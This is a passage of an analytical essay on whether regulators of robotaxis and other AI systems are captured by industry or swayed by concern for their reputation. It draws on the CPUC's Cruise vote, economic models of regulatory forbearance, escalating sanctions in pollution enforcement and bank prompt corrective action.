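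Wallach considers the standard exceptionally demanding. Carpenter and Moss concede that proof is incomplete even for their strongest candidate for capture, the board that regulated American airlines until the 1980s. They also accept that their test will miss some real cases, because they think false allegations of capture are far more common than overlooked cases. That trade-off is sensible for a scholar assigning blame, but a conflict-of-interest rule needs less proof, because a reasonable risk of bias is enough to justify making an official sit out a vote.

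### The former Cruise lawyer

In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo expand their paid driverless services in San Francisco, despite warnings from the city's police and fire officials. John Reynolds, one of the three commissioners who voted in favour, had worked for Cruise.

John Reynolds began his career in regulation at the commission. According to CPUC's *Commissioner John Reynolds*, he was one of its lawyers from 2013 to 2015, then advised one commissioner and briefly served as interim chief of staff to another, Genevieve Shiroma. In 2019 he became managing counsel at Cruise. Governor Gavin Newsom appointed him to the commission in December 2021, and the State Senate confirmed him in February 2023 (CPUC, 2023). Opponents sometimes overstated his role at Cruise. Teamsters' *CPUC Backtracks on Cruise, but Robotaxis Remain on California Roads* (2023),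 for example, calls him the company's "lead attorney".

According to Mission Local (2023), Reynolds said he had recused himself from votes on autonomous vehicles during his first year and was now using his "familiarity with this emerging technology". He accused opponents of relying on anecdotes. Bob Stern, who co-wrote California's Political Reform Act of 1974, said Reynolds could legally vote because the prohibition lasted only a year.

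A critic could give an account of the public interest here that is open to rebuttal. Shiroma, who cast the only vote against, wanted to wait three months so that the companies could explain how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. If the delay would have done little harm and the answers could have changed the decision, she was right. Reynolds replied that safety was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that thought he should have recused himself. His reply was convenient for Cruise, but California does divide the work this way, and commission staff gave San Diego's transit operator the same answer in 2026.

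The evidence of a shift towards Cruise's interests is weaker. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires industry to divert regulation consistently or repeatedly, and this was a single meeting. Reynolds also voted to approve Waymo, Cruise's main competitor. He would have had little reason to do that if he were favouring his old employer, although the vote is consistent with a general sympathy for the technology.

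The link between Cruise's actions and the outcome is weaker still. Two other commissioners voted the same way as John Reynolds, including Alice Reynolds, who LAist reports had previously been the governor's energy adviser. His vote may still have mattered, because one of the five commissioners was absent. If approval required a majority of all five, it would have failed without him. But to show capture, a critic would also need evidence that Cruise had acted to influence him or his colleagues improperly, which his past job and favourable vote do not provide. In an earlier controversy, emails between the commission and PG&E, a Californian utility, did provide evidence of private contact.

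California's rules let John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, vote on Cruise's expansion less than two years after he joined the commission. A longer recusal period would have removed the doubt about his impartiality, but it would also have excluded the commissioner who presumably knew most about the technology. Governor Newsom probably had the most power over Reynolds's career. In 2026, after the Teamsters had called for Reynolds to resign, Newsom made him the commission's president, according to CPUC's *President John Reynolds*. The appointment doesn't show what either man thought about robotaxis, since most of the commission's work concerns electricity, gas, water and telephones.

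### What studies of AI policy have found

Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, but many worried about its influence. They most often mentioned influence through *agenda-setting*, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider. This came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. The majority feared that rules would be too weak or that there would be none at all. Only three discussed the older worry that companies would use regulation to hold back competitors.

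The sample was small, and the interviews recorded what informed people believed, not what companies achieved. There was also almost no enforcement to discuss, because no rules for general-purpose AI were yet in force in the United States, Britain or the European Union. One interviewee said officials had let technology companies break existing rules for as long as ten years, in cases such as racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. The interviewee attributed this to enforcers' lack of understanding and capacity to respond rather than to capture.

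*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, analysed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material, their comments should have been full of references. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that industry can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone.

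The result is reassuring only about public comments, a fairly visible channel. Trade associations, which typically represent the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, so the companies may leave that work to their associations. A company that wants an agency to overlook a recurring failure is also more likely to make its case in a meeting or a confidential incident report than in a public comment.

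Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) reached a darker conclusion in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, describing the industry's influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. They examined news coverage of major international AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. Their method is good for cataloguing the techniques companies use but poorly suited to measuring how often those techniques work, because reporters are more likely to cover an apparent success than a meeting after which an official ignored the company's advice.

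None of these studies follows individual enforcement decisions the way Tabakovic and Wollmann followed individual patent decisions. Doing so for robotaxis would be very hard because only a few companies have held permits and the circumstances of each serious decision differ.

### Rivals and the case against permits

Organised interests other than robotaxi companies also take part in these hearings. Taxi drivers repeatedly protested against the San Francisco expansion as a threat to their livelihoods, and the Teamsters and the California Labor Federation opposed it too. Two union locals that supported it, representing electrical workers and janitors, had signed labour agreements with Cruise. Stigler's reasoning applies to all of these groups, because someone who stands to lose or gain a job has good reason to sit through a six-hour hearing.

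A regulator could therefore be too strict because of organised pressure. Carpenter and Moss note that unions and activists can also divert regulation from the public interest. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the point to AI in general, arguing that a central regulator would have to deal with the professions and industries that AI threatens as well as with AI companies. An interest in the outcome doesn't make a complaint false, and not every complaint came from a competitor. The Teamsters wanted to protect driving jobs, but the fire department, which complained about cars obstructing its crews, didn't compete with them for fares.

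Some critics conclude that governments should be wary of creating approval powers at all. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that rules written for a particular technology tend to favour established companies, which have the most to gain from shaping them, and that general law on matters such as fraud and injury can deal with most new harms. Peltzman has made the related point that even rules that may do good overall can favour large companies. As Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains, a large company can bear the cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective much more easily than a small one can. California's requirement of 50,000 test miles and a safety case could likewise deter a small robotaxi company more than Waymo.

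This is a real drawback of permits, but it doesn't show that an agency without them would be less open to influence. Carpenter and Moss's idea of corrosive capture includes companies getting regulation removed or left unenforced, and a company facing a weak regulator has no need to capture it. The critics' argument is also more about who enters the market than what happens after a system fails. A permit agency captured by an established company should be strict with newcomers and lenient with that company's failures. California's freeway order of November 2026 doesn't fit that pattern, because it burdened Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the state.

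## How does an agency's care for its reputation affect its willingness to stop a product?

An agency that cares about its reputation may hesitate to stop a product it has approved, because stopping it can look like admitting that the approval was a mistake. The same concern can make the agency act quickly once victims appear in the news, or once it finds that the company has misled it. Neither reaction requires pressure from industry, so an agency can be too lenient even if no company has captured it.

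### Whose opinion matters to an agency

*Agency reputation* is what an agency's audiences believe about its competence, honesty and power. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2011) also includes beliefs about the agency's history and mission. A drug regulator's audiences include legislators, judges, scientists, patients, journalists and drug companies, and they often want different things.

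The fullest account of how this works is *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of drug regulation at the FDA by Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who devised the test for capture with Moss. He argues that the FDA's reputation for competence and vigilance has been the main source of its power and one of the main constraints on that power. In a 2007 draft of the book's introduction, he writes that the public mostly saw the agency as a protector of patients, while drug companies saw it as something closer to a police officer, and that the agency needed both images.

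The thalidomide case shows how a good reputation can bring an agency more power. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, declined to approve the drug, which caused severe birth defects in other countries. A Senate subcommittee leaked the story to the Washington Post in July 1962, while a bill to strengthen the FDA was in trouble. Kelsey received a presidential medal in August, and by October Congress had given the agency power to judge drugs' effectiveness as well as their safety, according to a former FDA employee who reviewed Carpenter's book for Asterisk.

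*Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the four kinds of reputation that Carpenter distinguishes. With the delivery vans that ignore crossing guards, people might ask whether the agency got the right result (*performative*), has engineers who can understand the software (*technical*), followed the proper steps (*procedural*), and cares about the children (*moral*).

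One decision can improve an agency's reputation in one respect and damage it in another. An emergency order against the vans might protect children but look arbitrary if the agency never explained it. A former official made a similar complaint about the FDA in Axios' *The FDA's self-fulfilling prophecy trap* (2025), saying that its leaders wanted to get things done with as little process as possible, which made the agency look as though it was "making things up as it goes along".

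An agency's response also depends heavily on who is complaining. Economists and drug companies had long criticised the FDA for approving drugs later than European regulators did. In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer began to demand faster access to new medicines. Carpenter thinks these patients changed the agency's behaviour far more than the earlier critics had, because they threatened its moral reputation. An agency that responds to its audiences may not respond most to the largest harm. A robotaxi service might save many people from drunk drivers, for example, but those people do not form an audience that the agency would respond to.

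### Why a cautious regulator can look captured

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) had earlier put part of this argument into mathematical form. In its model, large, established firms get better treatment from a regulator even when every firm has the same political influence.

The regulator is reviewing a product and doesn't know how dangerous it is. Trial results arrive over time, and by time *t* the total harm observed is

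*X*(*t*) = *d* × *t* + *σ* × *z*(*t*)

where *d* is the true rate at which the product harms people, *z*(*t*) is random noise and *σ* is the size of the noise. The regulator starts with a rough guess about *d* and revises it as results come in.

Approval brings the agency a political gain, *A*, from the people who want the product. It also costs the agency some of its reputation for protecting the public, in proportion to *d*. If waiting could teach it nothing, the agency would approve the product as soon as its estimate of the danger fell below *δA*, where *δ* is the rate at which it discounts the future (this turns a one-off gain into a yearly amount). Because waiting does teach it something, the agency holds out for more:

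estimated danger ≤ *δA* − margin for uncertainty

The margin that Carpenter's regulator demands before approving a product shrinks as evidence accumulates. The regulator demands it only because it treats approval as irreversible, not because it particularly dislikes risk. Real agencies can order or request recalls, but Carpenter leaves them out of the model on the grounds that they can't repair the agency's reputation. By the time a product has done enough harm to need a recall, observers have already concluded that the agency should never have approved it.

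Suppose that approval is worth as much to the agency as avoiding 12 injuries a year. A company it has never dealt with submits a product that seems likely to cause 9 a year. The agency knows so little about the company that it wants a margin of 4, which lowers its limit to 8, so it waits. A company it has known for years submits a product that seems likely to cause 10. The agency wants a margin of only 1 for this company, which puts the limit at 11, so it approves this product first even though it seems more dangerous.

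The agency approves familiar firms' products faster because it knows more about those firms, though to an outsider this would look like favouritism. Carpenter finds that a familiar firm with a below-average safety record can still get quicker approval than an unknown one, provided its record is not too bad. The first product for a disease also tends to be approved faster than later ones, because patients who have no treatment press hardest for approval. Large companies often develop that first product. Carpenter's model is about drugs, but the same reasoning suggests that California might reasonably approve a new service area for Waymo sooner than one for a newcomer.

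The model is less convincing about what happens after approval. Even if a recall can't restore an agency's lost reputation, it can prevent further damage by preventing more injuries. The FDA's reputation suffered badly in 2004 because the agency had been slow to act on evidence that Vioxx, a popular painkiller, caused heart attacks and strokes. To explain why an agency would hesitate to stop a product it knows is failing, a model has to include some way in which stopping the product harms the agency.

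### When closing one firm discredits the others

*Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance* (Morrison and White, 2013) models a regulator that licenses one bank and later a second. Sound banks monitor the projects they lend to, but unsound banks can't, so their projects fail more often. Depositors can't tell which banks are sound, so they rely on the regulator's screening, but nobody, including the regulator, knows how good that screening is. A good regulator picks sound banks most of the time, while a bad regulator picks them only half the time.

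After the first bank opens, an audit may reveal to the regulator that the bank is unsound. Closing it would recover more money than leaving it open, so the regulator would close it if there were no other banks. But depositors would see the closure and conclude that the regulator is probably bad at screening. They might then refuse to use the second bank, even though it has no financial connection to the first.

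Depositors will avoid some banks that would benefit society, because bankers keep part of what a successful bank earns. A regulator that cares only about the public may therefore do best to leave an unsound bank open and keep quiet about its condition.

These figures are invented but follow the model's reasoning. A good regulator's banks are sound 90% of the time. Sound banks succeed 95% of the time and unsound ones 60%. Good and bad regulators are equally likely to detect an unsound bank. Depositors will use the second bank if it has at least a 62% chance of being sound. Society benefits from the second bank if that chance is above 52%, gaining $1 million for each percentage point above that level. Leaving the unsound bank open wastes $2 million on average.

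| Initial chance that the regulator is good | Chance that the second bank is sound | …after the regulator closes the first bank | …after the first bank stays open and fails | Best policy for the first bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 66% | 55% | 58% | Close it |
| 50% | 70% | 57% | 61% | Leave it open |
| 60% | 74% | 59% | 64% | Leave it open |
| 95% | 88% | 82% | 85% | Close it |

In the 60% row, there is a 6% chance (0.6 × 0.1) that the regulator is good and has licensed an unsound bank, and a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that it is bad and has done so. Once depositors learn that the first bank was unsound, they put the chance that the regulator is good at 6 in 26, about 23%. The second bank then has only a 59% chance of being sound, so depositors stay away. Closing the first bank saves $2 million but loses a second bank worth about $7 million. If the regulator leaves the first bank open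 and it fails, depositors lower their estimate of the regulator less, because sound banks sometimes fail too, and the second bank survives.

A regulator with a 50% chance of being good is in a worse position, because depositors will abandon the second bank if the first one fails, whether or not the regulator closes it. Tolerance works only if the unsound bank happens to succeed, which Morrison and White call gambling for resurrection. At 50%, the gamble is worth about $2.8 million, slightly more than it costs. At 40%, it is worth only $1.6 million, so the regulator should close the bank. At 95%, the regulator should also close it, because depositors will still trust the second bank. In this model, regulators with middling reputations have the most reason to tolerate failure.

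Morrison and White also ask whether the law should force regulators to disclose what they find. Mandatory disclosure assures depositors that the regulator will close any bank it finds to be unsound, so they can expect to get more of their money back and are more willing to deposit. This is valuable when the public barely trusts the regulator. But disclosure also prevents a quiet rescue later, so secrecy is better for a regulator with a middling reputation, while the choice makes no difference for a highly trusted one.

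They see signs of this in the financial crisis of 2007–08. Northern Rock, a British bank, suffered a run when the Bank of England announced emergency funding for it. HBOS and RBS, two other British banks, received secret loans and did not suffer a run. The contrast fits the model, but three banks are very little evidence, and they differed in other ways.

A more basic problem with recommending secrecy is that it requires a public-spirited regulator. Morrison and White contrast their model with an earlier one by Arnoud Boot and Anjan Thakor, in which the regulator cares about its own career and forbearance is never the best policy. The public would have to decide which kind of regulator it had without knowing what it was hiding.

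### Would the argument apply to AI permits?

Morrison and White write only about banks, so applying their argument to an agency that licenses several AI companies is an inference. The argument would hold there only under fairly demanding conditions.

Stopping one company's product would damage confidence in the others only if the public judged them mainly by the agency's approval. Bank depositors have little else to go on, but robotaxi passengers can look at crash statistics, and many have ridden in the cars. Waymo has expanded since California took away Cruise's permits. This is only one case, but it suggests that confidence in one operator can survive the removal of another.

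The failure would also have to reflect badly on the agency's screening. If a company has updated its software a dozen times since the agency approved it, a new fault is weak evidence about whether the original approval was sound, though it may be better evidence about how the agency supervises updates.

Protecting the other companies would make sense only if they were safer than whatever people would use instead, because a general loss of confidence would then do harm. If their software had the same fault, the public would be right to lose confidence in them, and the agency's silence would only hide the problem for longer.

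The agency would also have to be able to keep the failure quiet. Most people can't see a bank's bad loans, but a group of parents might watch a delivery van drive past a crossing guard. Morrison and White accept that public forbearance does nothing for a regulator's reputation. Diagnostic software is closer to their case, since a regulator might be the only one to notice the same error occurring in many hospitals.

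Even then, tolerating faulty diagnostic software could injure patients, while tolerating an unsound bank in the model wastes money. Keeping the fault secret would also stop doctors from double-checking the results. So I would be wary of using the model to justify concealing AI failures.

 The temptation it describes may be real all the same.

Morrison and White discuss one remedy, giving the power to license and the power to close to different agencies. An agency that never approved a product has less to lose by stopping it. NHTSA is in roughly this position, since a recall doesn't contradict an earlier approval of its own, but the California DMV is not. However, dividing authority can slow the response. Critics blamed the delay in rescuing Northern Rock on Britain's division of banking regulation among three bodies.

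### Why an agency may resist reversing itself

Officials' reluctance to reverse an approval is a more serious problem when they care about their reputation for its own sake. Suppose an official approved the delivery vans in January and learns in May that the first software update hasn't worked. If she suspends the permit, everyone learns about the problem immediately. If she waits, the second update may work, and then few people will ever ask about the approval. Waiting mostly benefits her, but the children at the crossing bear most of the risk.

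The last row of the banking table shows how this differs from public-spirited forbearance. A regulator with a 95% chance of being good should close the unsound bank, because the second bank will survive. But closing it lowers the regulator's own reputation from 95% to 79%. If the regulator leaves the bank open, its reputation falls only to 88% if the bank fails, and rises if the bank succeeds. An official who cared only about looking competent would leave it open, at the public's expense. (Clare Leaver's model of utility regulators rests on a related motive, the wish to avoid criticism.)

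Stopping a product doesn't always make an agency look incompetent, though. The figures in the table assume that good and bad regulators are equally likely to detect an unsound bank. Morrison and White show that if good regulators are sufficiently better at detection, closing a bank damages the regulator's reputation less than letting it fail. With the table's other figures unchanged, this happens once a good regulator is nearly twice as likely as a bad one to detect the problem. Depositors then take the closure partly as evidence that the regulator is competent.

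An agency may be able to encourage this view by saying, when it grants a permit, that it expects to find some faults and will restrict the service when it does. A later restriction then looks like the system working as intended, whereas it would look like a reversal if the agency had presented the permit as a guarantee of safety.

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the first crash, which is consistent with a reluctance to reverse its own approval. The agency had certified the aircraft, and grounding it would have raised awkward questions about how it had done so. But the FAA may simply have believed its estimate of the risk, and the decision alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

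### When stopping is the safer choice for officials

Once a product has identifiable victims, an agency can lose more public trust by waiting than by admitting a mistake. According to Asterisk, 61% of Americans in 2000 thought the FDA was doing a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective, but only 36% did by 2006, after the Vioxx scandal. Vioxx can't explain the whole drop, since trust in other institutions was falling too. Still, an FDA official who remembered those years would have had good reason to act faster the next time.

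Victims can also push an agency to be more lenient. The AIDS patients who protested against the FDA were victims of delay, and they wanted it to approve more drugs. The effect depends on which victims the agency's audiences can see, and with robotaxis those are mostly people a driverless car has hit. Concern for its reputation will therefore tend to make an agency too strict after a widely reported injury, and perhaps too lenient before one.

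Stopping a product is even easier for an agency if the company has misled it. The agency can say that it approved the product on false information, so the reversal no longer implies that its own judgement was poor. If it left the product in use, other companies would learn that they could get away with deceiving it. Carpenter's account implies that this would harm the agency, since an agency that companies don't fear has to rely much more on its formal powers.

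There is some statistical evidence that a company's record changes how regulators respond to it. *Regulatory Balancing Acts* examined the FDA's approvals of medical devices from 2002 to 2021. Companies that lobbied generally got faster approval, but after a product recall, lobbying could be associated with slower approval instead. The study's explanation is that regulators normally take continued contact with a company as a sign that it has dealt with the foreseeable risks, but after a recall they suspect that their confidence was misplaced and examine the company more closely.

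This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of capture, in which lobbying wins a company leniency whenever it needs it. But the study measured how quickly the FDA approved devices, and an agency could well become stricter about a company's next product while leaving the faulty one in use. Companies that lobby after a recall may also have weaker products than those that don't.

Officials can't count on a good decision to improve their reputation. The FDA authorised safe and effective COVID-19 vaccines in record time, and its reputation then suffered one of its sharpest falls. The Asterisk reviewer blames political polarisation and a general collapse of trust in experts. If the reviewer is correct, officials may conclude that they should worry less about making the right decision and more about which audience it will anger.

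### How to tell reputation from capture

An agency may tolerate a failing product because it wants to protect its reputation or because it has been captured by the industry it regulates. Either could also explain a sudden crackdown after a well-publicised accident, which Peltzman's model predicts.

Carpenter's 2004 model suggests better tests for distinguishing it from capture theory in approvals. If large companies get faster decisions because the agency knows them, most of their advantage should disappear when researchers compare companies with the same number of previous applications. If the cause is political influence, the advantage should remain. Mary Olson, whose work Carpenter cites, found that drug companies with more employees and more previous applications got quicker approvals between 1990 and 1992, which both theories predict. Carpenter's model also predicts that the first product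 for a disease will have a bigger advantage when patients are well organised, whereas under capture theory the advantage would depend on how well organised the producers are.

The most useful evidence on decisions to stop a product would probably come from changes of personnel. New officials have little reason to defend an approval that their predecessors granted. If an agency becomes stricter with an old product soon after the people who approved it leave, while the company's lobbying stays the same, concern for reputation is a likelier explanation for the earlier leniency than lobbying. New leaders often bring new policies, so researchers would need to check that the agency hadn't also become stricter with products approved after the change of personnel.

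Company size can also help distinguish an agency protecting its record from a captured one. An agency protecting its record would be reluctant to reverse its approval of even a small company with no lobbyists, while a captured agency would have no reason to be. But Morrison and White's "too old to fail" argument implies that a regulator would be most lenient with companies it has supervised for a long time, because their failures reflect worst on it. Older companies also tend to be larger and better connected, so a researcher would have to find a small company that the agency has supervised for a long time, or a large one that it has only recently begun to supervise.

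## Do conditional permits make it easier to stop a failing system, or easier to keep it running?

Conditional permits make it easier to restrict a failing system and harder to stop it completely. An agency that can order a small cut in service will act against faults it would otherwise have ignored, but it will also order the small cut in some cases where it would otherwise have suspended the permit. Whether this is a good trade depends on whether the restriction works, and on whether anything makes the agency go further if it doesn't.

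### When the only penalty is too large to use

Some regulators' only real power is to revoke a licence. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the example of taking a television station off the air. The public would accept this only after an extraordinary offence, and the station's owners know it, so the threat does little to deter ordinary misconduct. Very strict laws can also reduce enforcement in criminal cases. Juries that think death is too harsh a sentence for rape won't convict rapists, and many police officers won't arrest drunk drivers if every arrest means prison.

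Ayres and Braithwaite propose a series of increasingly severe sanctions, which they draw as a pyramid because most cases should end near the bottom. In their example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. It escalates when the company resists and eases off when the company cooperates, a strategy game theorists call tit-for-tat.

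The intermediate steps also make stalling less profitable. Ayres and Braithwaite cite work by Langbein and Kerwin showing that a company may sensibly hold out even when complying would cost less than the penalty, because it can negotiate a cheaper deal later. A penalty that rises the longer the company holds out makes waiting expensive.

Ayres and Braithwaite also argue that a heavier penalty at the top leads to more cooperation at the bottom. Their evidence was thin. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found that some almost never used their enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or halting an oil rig. Companies may have obeyed because they feared those powers, but an agency too timid or too friendly to act would have left the same record. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data couldn't show how well the agencies achieved their goals.

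The ladder of sanctions works best on a company that could comply but would rather not. A robotaxi developer may want to fix a fault but not know how. A bigger fine won't provide the solution, though it may lead the company to assign more engineers to the problem. Restricting where the vehicles drive reduces the harm even while the fault remains. For AI systems, then, a sanction's direct effect on harm matters at least as much as the pressure it puts on the company.

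### A restriction can replace inaction or suspension

In an invented example, suspending a service loses society 100 units of benefit a year and removes all the harm the service does. Restricting it loses 15 units of benefit and removes 30 units of harm. The agency wants to minimize the sum of lost benefits and remaining harm.

| Harm if the service continues unchanged | Total if the agency does nothing | Total if it restricts | Total if it suspends |
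|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 25 | 100 |
| 110 | 110 | 95 | 100 |

When the harm is 40, an agency that can only suspend the service does nothing. If the agency can also restrict the service, it does that instead of nothing, which lowers the total to 25. When the harm is 110, an agency that can only suspend the service does so, for a total of 100. An agency with both powers restricts the service instead of suspending it, for a total of 95.

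With these numbers, restriction replaces inaction when the harm is between 15 and 100, and replaces suspension only when the harm is between 100 and 115. More generally, if suspension causes a loss of *S*, and a restriction causes a loss of *c* and removes *r* units of harm, an agency with both powers suspends only when the harm exceeds *S* + (*r* − *c*). The better the restriction, the greater the harm must be before the agency stops the service.

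Restriction is efficient in theory, but it shifts some of the loss to the people at risk. At a harm of 110, suspension would spare them all harm, while restriction leaves them with 80 units. Most of what society saves goes to the company and its customers.

A small shortfall in what the restriction achieves can also erase this advantage. At a harm of 110, the restriction has to remove at least 25 units to beat suspension. If it removes only 20, the total is 105 and the agency has wrongly let the service continue. The company will usually know more than the agency about what a restriction will achieve, and it has a strong incentive to give an optimistic estimate.

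An agency that worries about its own standing can do worse with the power to restrict a permit than without it. Suppose that suspending the permit would bring officials an extra 30 units of loss from embarrassment and lawsuits, which society doesn't share, and that restricting it would bring them no extra loss. At a harm of 140, officials who can only suspend will still do so, because their loss from suspending is 130. Officials who can also restrict will do that instead, because their loss is then 125. Society's total loss is then 125 rather than 100. At a harm of 40, though, the power to restrict still improves matters, since those officials would otherwise do nothing. So adding this power probably helps with moderate faults even when officials are self-interested, but it can worsen the outcome when faults are serious.

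### What repeat polluters do when penalties rise

The best statistical evidence on escalating sanctions comes from air pollution regulation. The U.S. Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts classify plants with serious or repeated violations as "high priority violators". These plants face more inspections and higher fines until they resolve every outstanding violation.

In 2011, a closed valve at a large Texas oil refinery caused a leak of benzene and other pollutants, and regulators classified the refinery as a high priority violator. When it had another minor release in 2012, they doubled the fine because of that status. The refinery returned to ordinary supervision in 2013, after investing twice in pollution control and monitoring.

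*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated how much this escalation achieves, using records of inspections, violations, fines and investments at 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. High-priority violators made a major investment in 17.5% of quarters, compared with 4.9% for ordinary violators. This comparison alone doesn't show that escalation caused the additional investment, because the worst violators also have the most to fix.

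Blundell and colleagues built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing now against the fines, inspections and loss of standing it can expect if it waits. From the plants' actual choices, they inferred how strongly plants wanted to avoid each of these. For the most common type of plant, making an investment was as unwelcome as paying a $450,000 fine. The researchers then simulated what plants would do under different rules for fines.

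| Rule for fines | Average fine per plant per quarter | Pollution damage per plant per quarter | Share of plants that are high priority violators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing escalation | $320 | $1.53 million | 1.4% |
| Same fine for all violators, total fines unchanged | $320 | $4.04 million | 30.8% |
| Same fine for all violators, pollution unchanged | $1,980 | $1.53 million | 2.8% |
| Fines doubled for high priority violators | $360 | $1.48 million | 1.0% |

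Without escalation, pollution damage would be 164% higher for the same total fines, or fines would have to be 519% higher to keep pollution at the same level. The estimates are imprecise (the $4.04 million has a standard error of $1.19 million), but the direction is clear. Escalation gives a plant that has just broken the rules a chance to invest before the heavy fines begin, and the plant knows they will begin if it doesn't.

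In the simulation, doubling the top fine reduced pollution damage by only about 3%. This is better evidence for having several levels of penalty than for Ayres and Braithwaite's idea that a heavier top penalty makes the lower ones work. But the simulation included only fines, and the threat of closing a plant might have a different effect.

Escalation is valuable here because imposing fines is a burden on the regulator. If it weren't, the regulator could charge violators for the extra damage they do. In the simulation, charging them this way cut pollution damage by 14%, but the average fine was 173 times as high, and no agency is likely to be able to impose fines that large. The study also compares escalating fines with flat ones, so it doesn't show whether regulators with partial sanctions close too few plants. And a polluter can usually buy equipment that is known to work, while the developer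 of a failing AI system often has no proven fix available.

*Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) examines whether penalties should depend on a plant's own record or its owner's. It covers 7,379 plants in Texas, where the state scores each plant's record and the combined record of all plants under the same owner. Leisten and Vreugdenhil simulated extra inspections for firms that own several plants. Compared with spreading the same number of extra inspections without regard to past violations, targeting plants with bad records reduced the social cost of pollution, as the regulator appears to value it, by 55%. Targeting owners with bad records reduced it by 76%. Most of the gain came from owners behaving better at all their plants, because a violation at one brought inspectors to the others.

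The case for a company-wide record should be even stronger for AI than for plants, because a company's robotaxis share most of their software, while its plants may share a bad manager. A regulator that treats each new city or permit as a fresh start would ignore much of what it knows, and would let a company return to the lowest level of enforcement with the same fault.

### Taking away the freedom to wait

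An agency with the power to escalate enforcement doesn't have to use it. It can respond to the fifth failure with another warning letter, and it will often want to if it dislikes admitting mistakes. Lawmakers can limit this discretion by giving the permit an expiry date, setting a numerical threshold that triggers action, or making the company prove that it has solved the problem.

An expiry date reverses the effect of doing nothing. Under a permanent permit like California's, a system keeps running if officials can't agree or never get round to the file. Under a permit that lapses after a year, it stops. Letting a permit lapse is also less embarrassing for an agency than revoking one, because the agency never said the permission would last. (The FDA's accelerated approval of drugs relies on a related idea, permission in exchange for later proof.)

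Even when permits have expiry dates, renewal can become a formality. A robotaxi service may have a few hundred regular passengers when it gets its permit and 100,000 when the permit comes up for renewal, so refusing would disrupt far more people. Short permits also make officials spend time reviewing companies with no problems. It may work better to put an expiry date only on the activities regulators have doubts about. For example, a company could have a lasting permit for ordinary streets and a six-month one for freeways at night.

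Making the company prove its fix works can change the outcome even when everyone agrees on the evidence. Suppose the delivery vans used to miss one crossing guard in every 10,000, and after an update they pass 10,000 guards without a mistake. They would have had a 37% chance of doing this even if the update had done nothing. This evidence can't prove either that the fault remains or that it is gone, so the vans keep driving past schools if the burden of proof is on the agency, and stay away if it is on the company.

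To bring that 37% down to 5%, the company would need about 30,000 encounters with guards in a row without a miss. It could log many of these encounters with a test driver on board, at little risk to children. But for a fault that occurs once in ten million miles, the same standard would require 30 million miles without a failure, which would in effect be a permanent ban. The regulator would have to allow other evidence, such as a demonstration that the company's engineers understand the cause and can reproduce the failure in the old software but not in the new.

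A numerical trigger limits officials' discretion most, because lawmakers decide in advance what result will require action. Officials can then tell a company that they have no choice, which protects them from lobbying and from their own optimism. But the trigger also prevents them from using relevant knowledge that the number doesn't reflect.

### The American experiment with banks

The United States has tried numerical triggers on a large scale in banking. A bank's *capital* is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. This capital absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures deposits, so a bank running out of it is close to costing other people money.

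In the 1980s, regulators had wide discretion over how to handle banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 such cases. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that the regulators preferred to work with banks informally. In about half of the cases, their efforts neither raised the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem.

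Later that year Congress introduced *prompt corrective action*. Regulators must sort every bank into one of five categories by its capital, and take increasingly severe steps as the bank falls into lower categories. An undercapitalised bank must limit its growth and submit a plan for restoring its capital. If a bank becomes critically undercapitalised, regulators generally have 90 days to close it. A companion provision let regulators act on other weaknesses, such as poor management or risky lending, but didn't require them to.

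The system faced little strain for 15 years. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* (2007) concluded that regulators had used the new powers properly in the cases it reviewed, but the economy had been strong, and no bank failed between June 2004 and January 2007. The financial crisis followed, and by 2011 more than 300 banks had failed, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011).

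The triggers did reduce forbearance once a bank had crossed the threshold. The Offices of Inspector General of the FDIC, Treasury and Federal Reserve (2011), in *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation*, found that regulators had generally taken the required steps and had promptly closed critically undercapitalised banks. The steps also helped to stop desperate banks from taking risky bets to try to recover, a common problem in the 1980s.

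But by then it was usually too late. Of the 489 banks that became undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010, 291 failed. More than 80% of all the banks that failed had been on a regulatory watch list, for over a year on average. But GAO found that in many cases regulators had done nothing, or had acted only in the last days before the bank failed or became undercapitalised. The inspectors general were less critical, finding that 86% of the undercapitalised banks in their sample had received a formal enforcement order, usually before their capital fell too low, although generally after their finances had begun to deteriorate. On either account, the law stopped regulators from delaying once a bank hit the trigger, but still let them delay until then.

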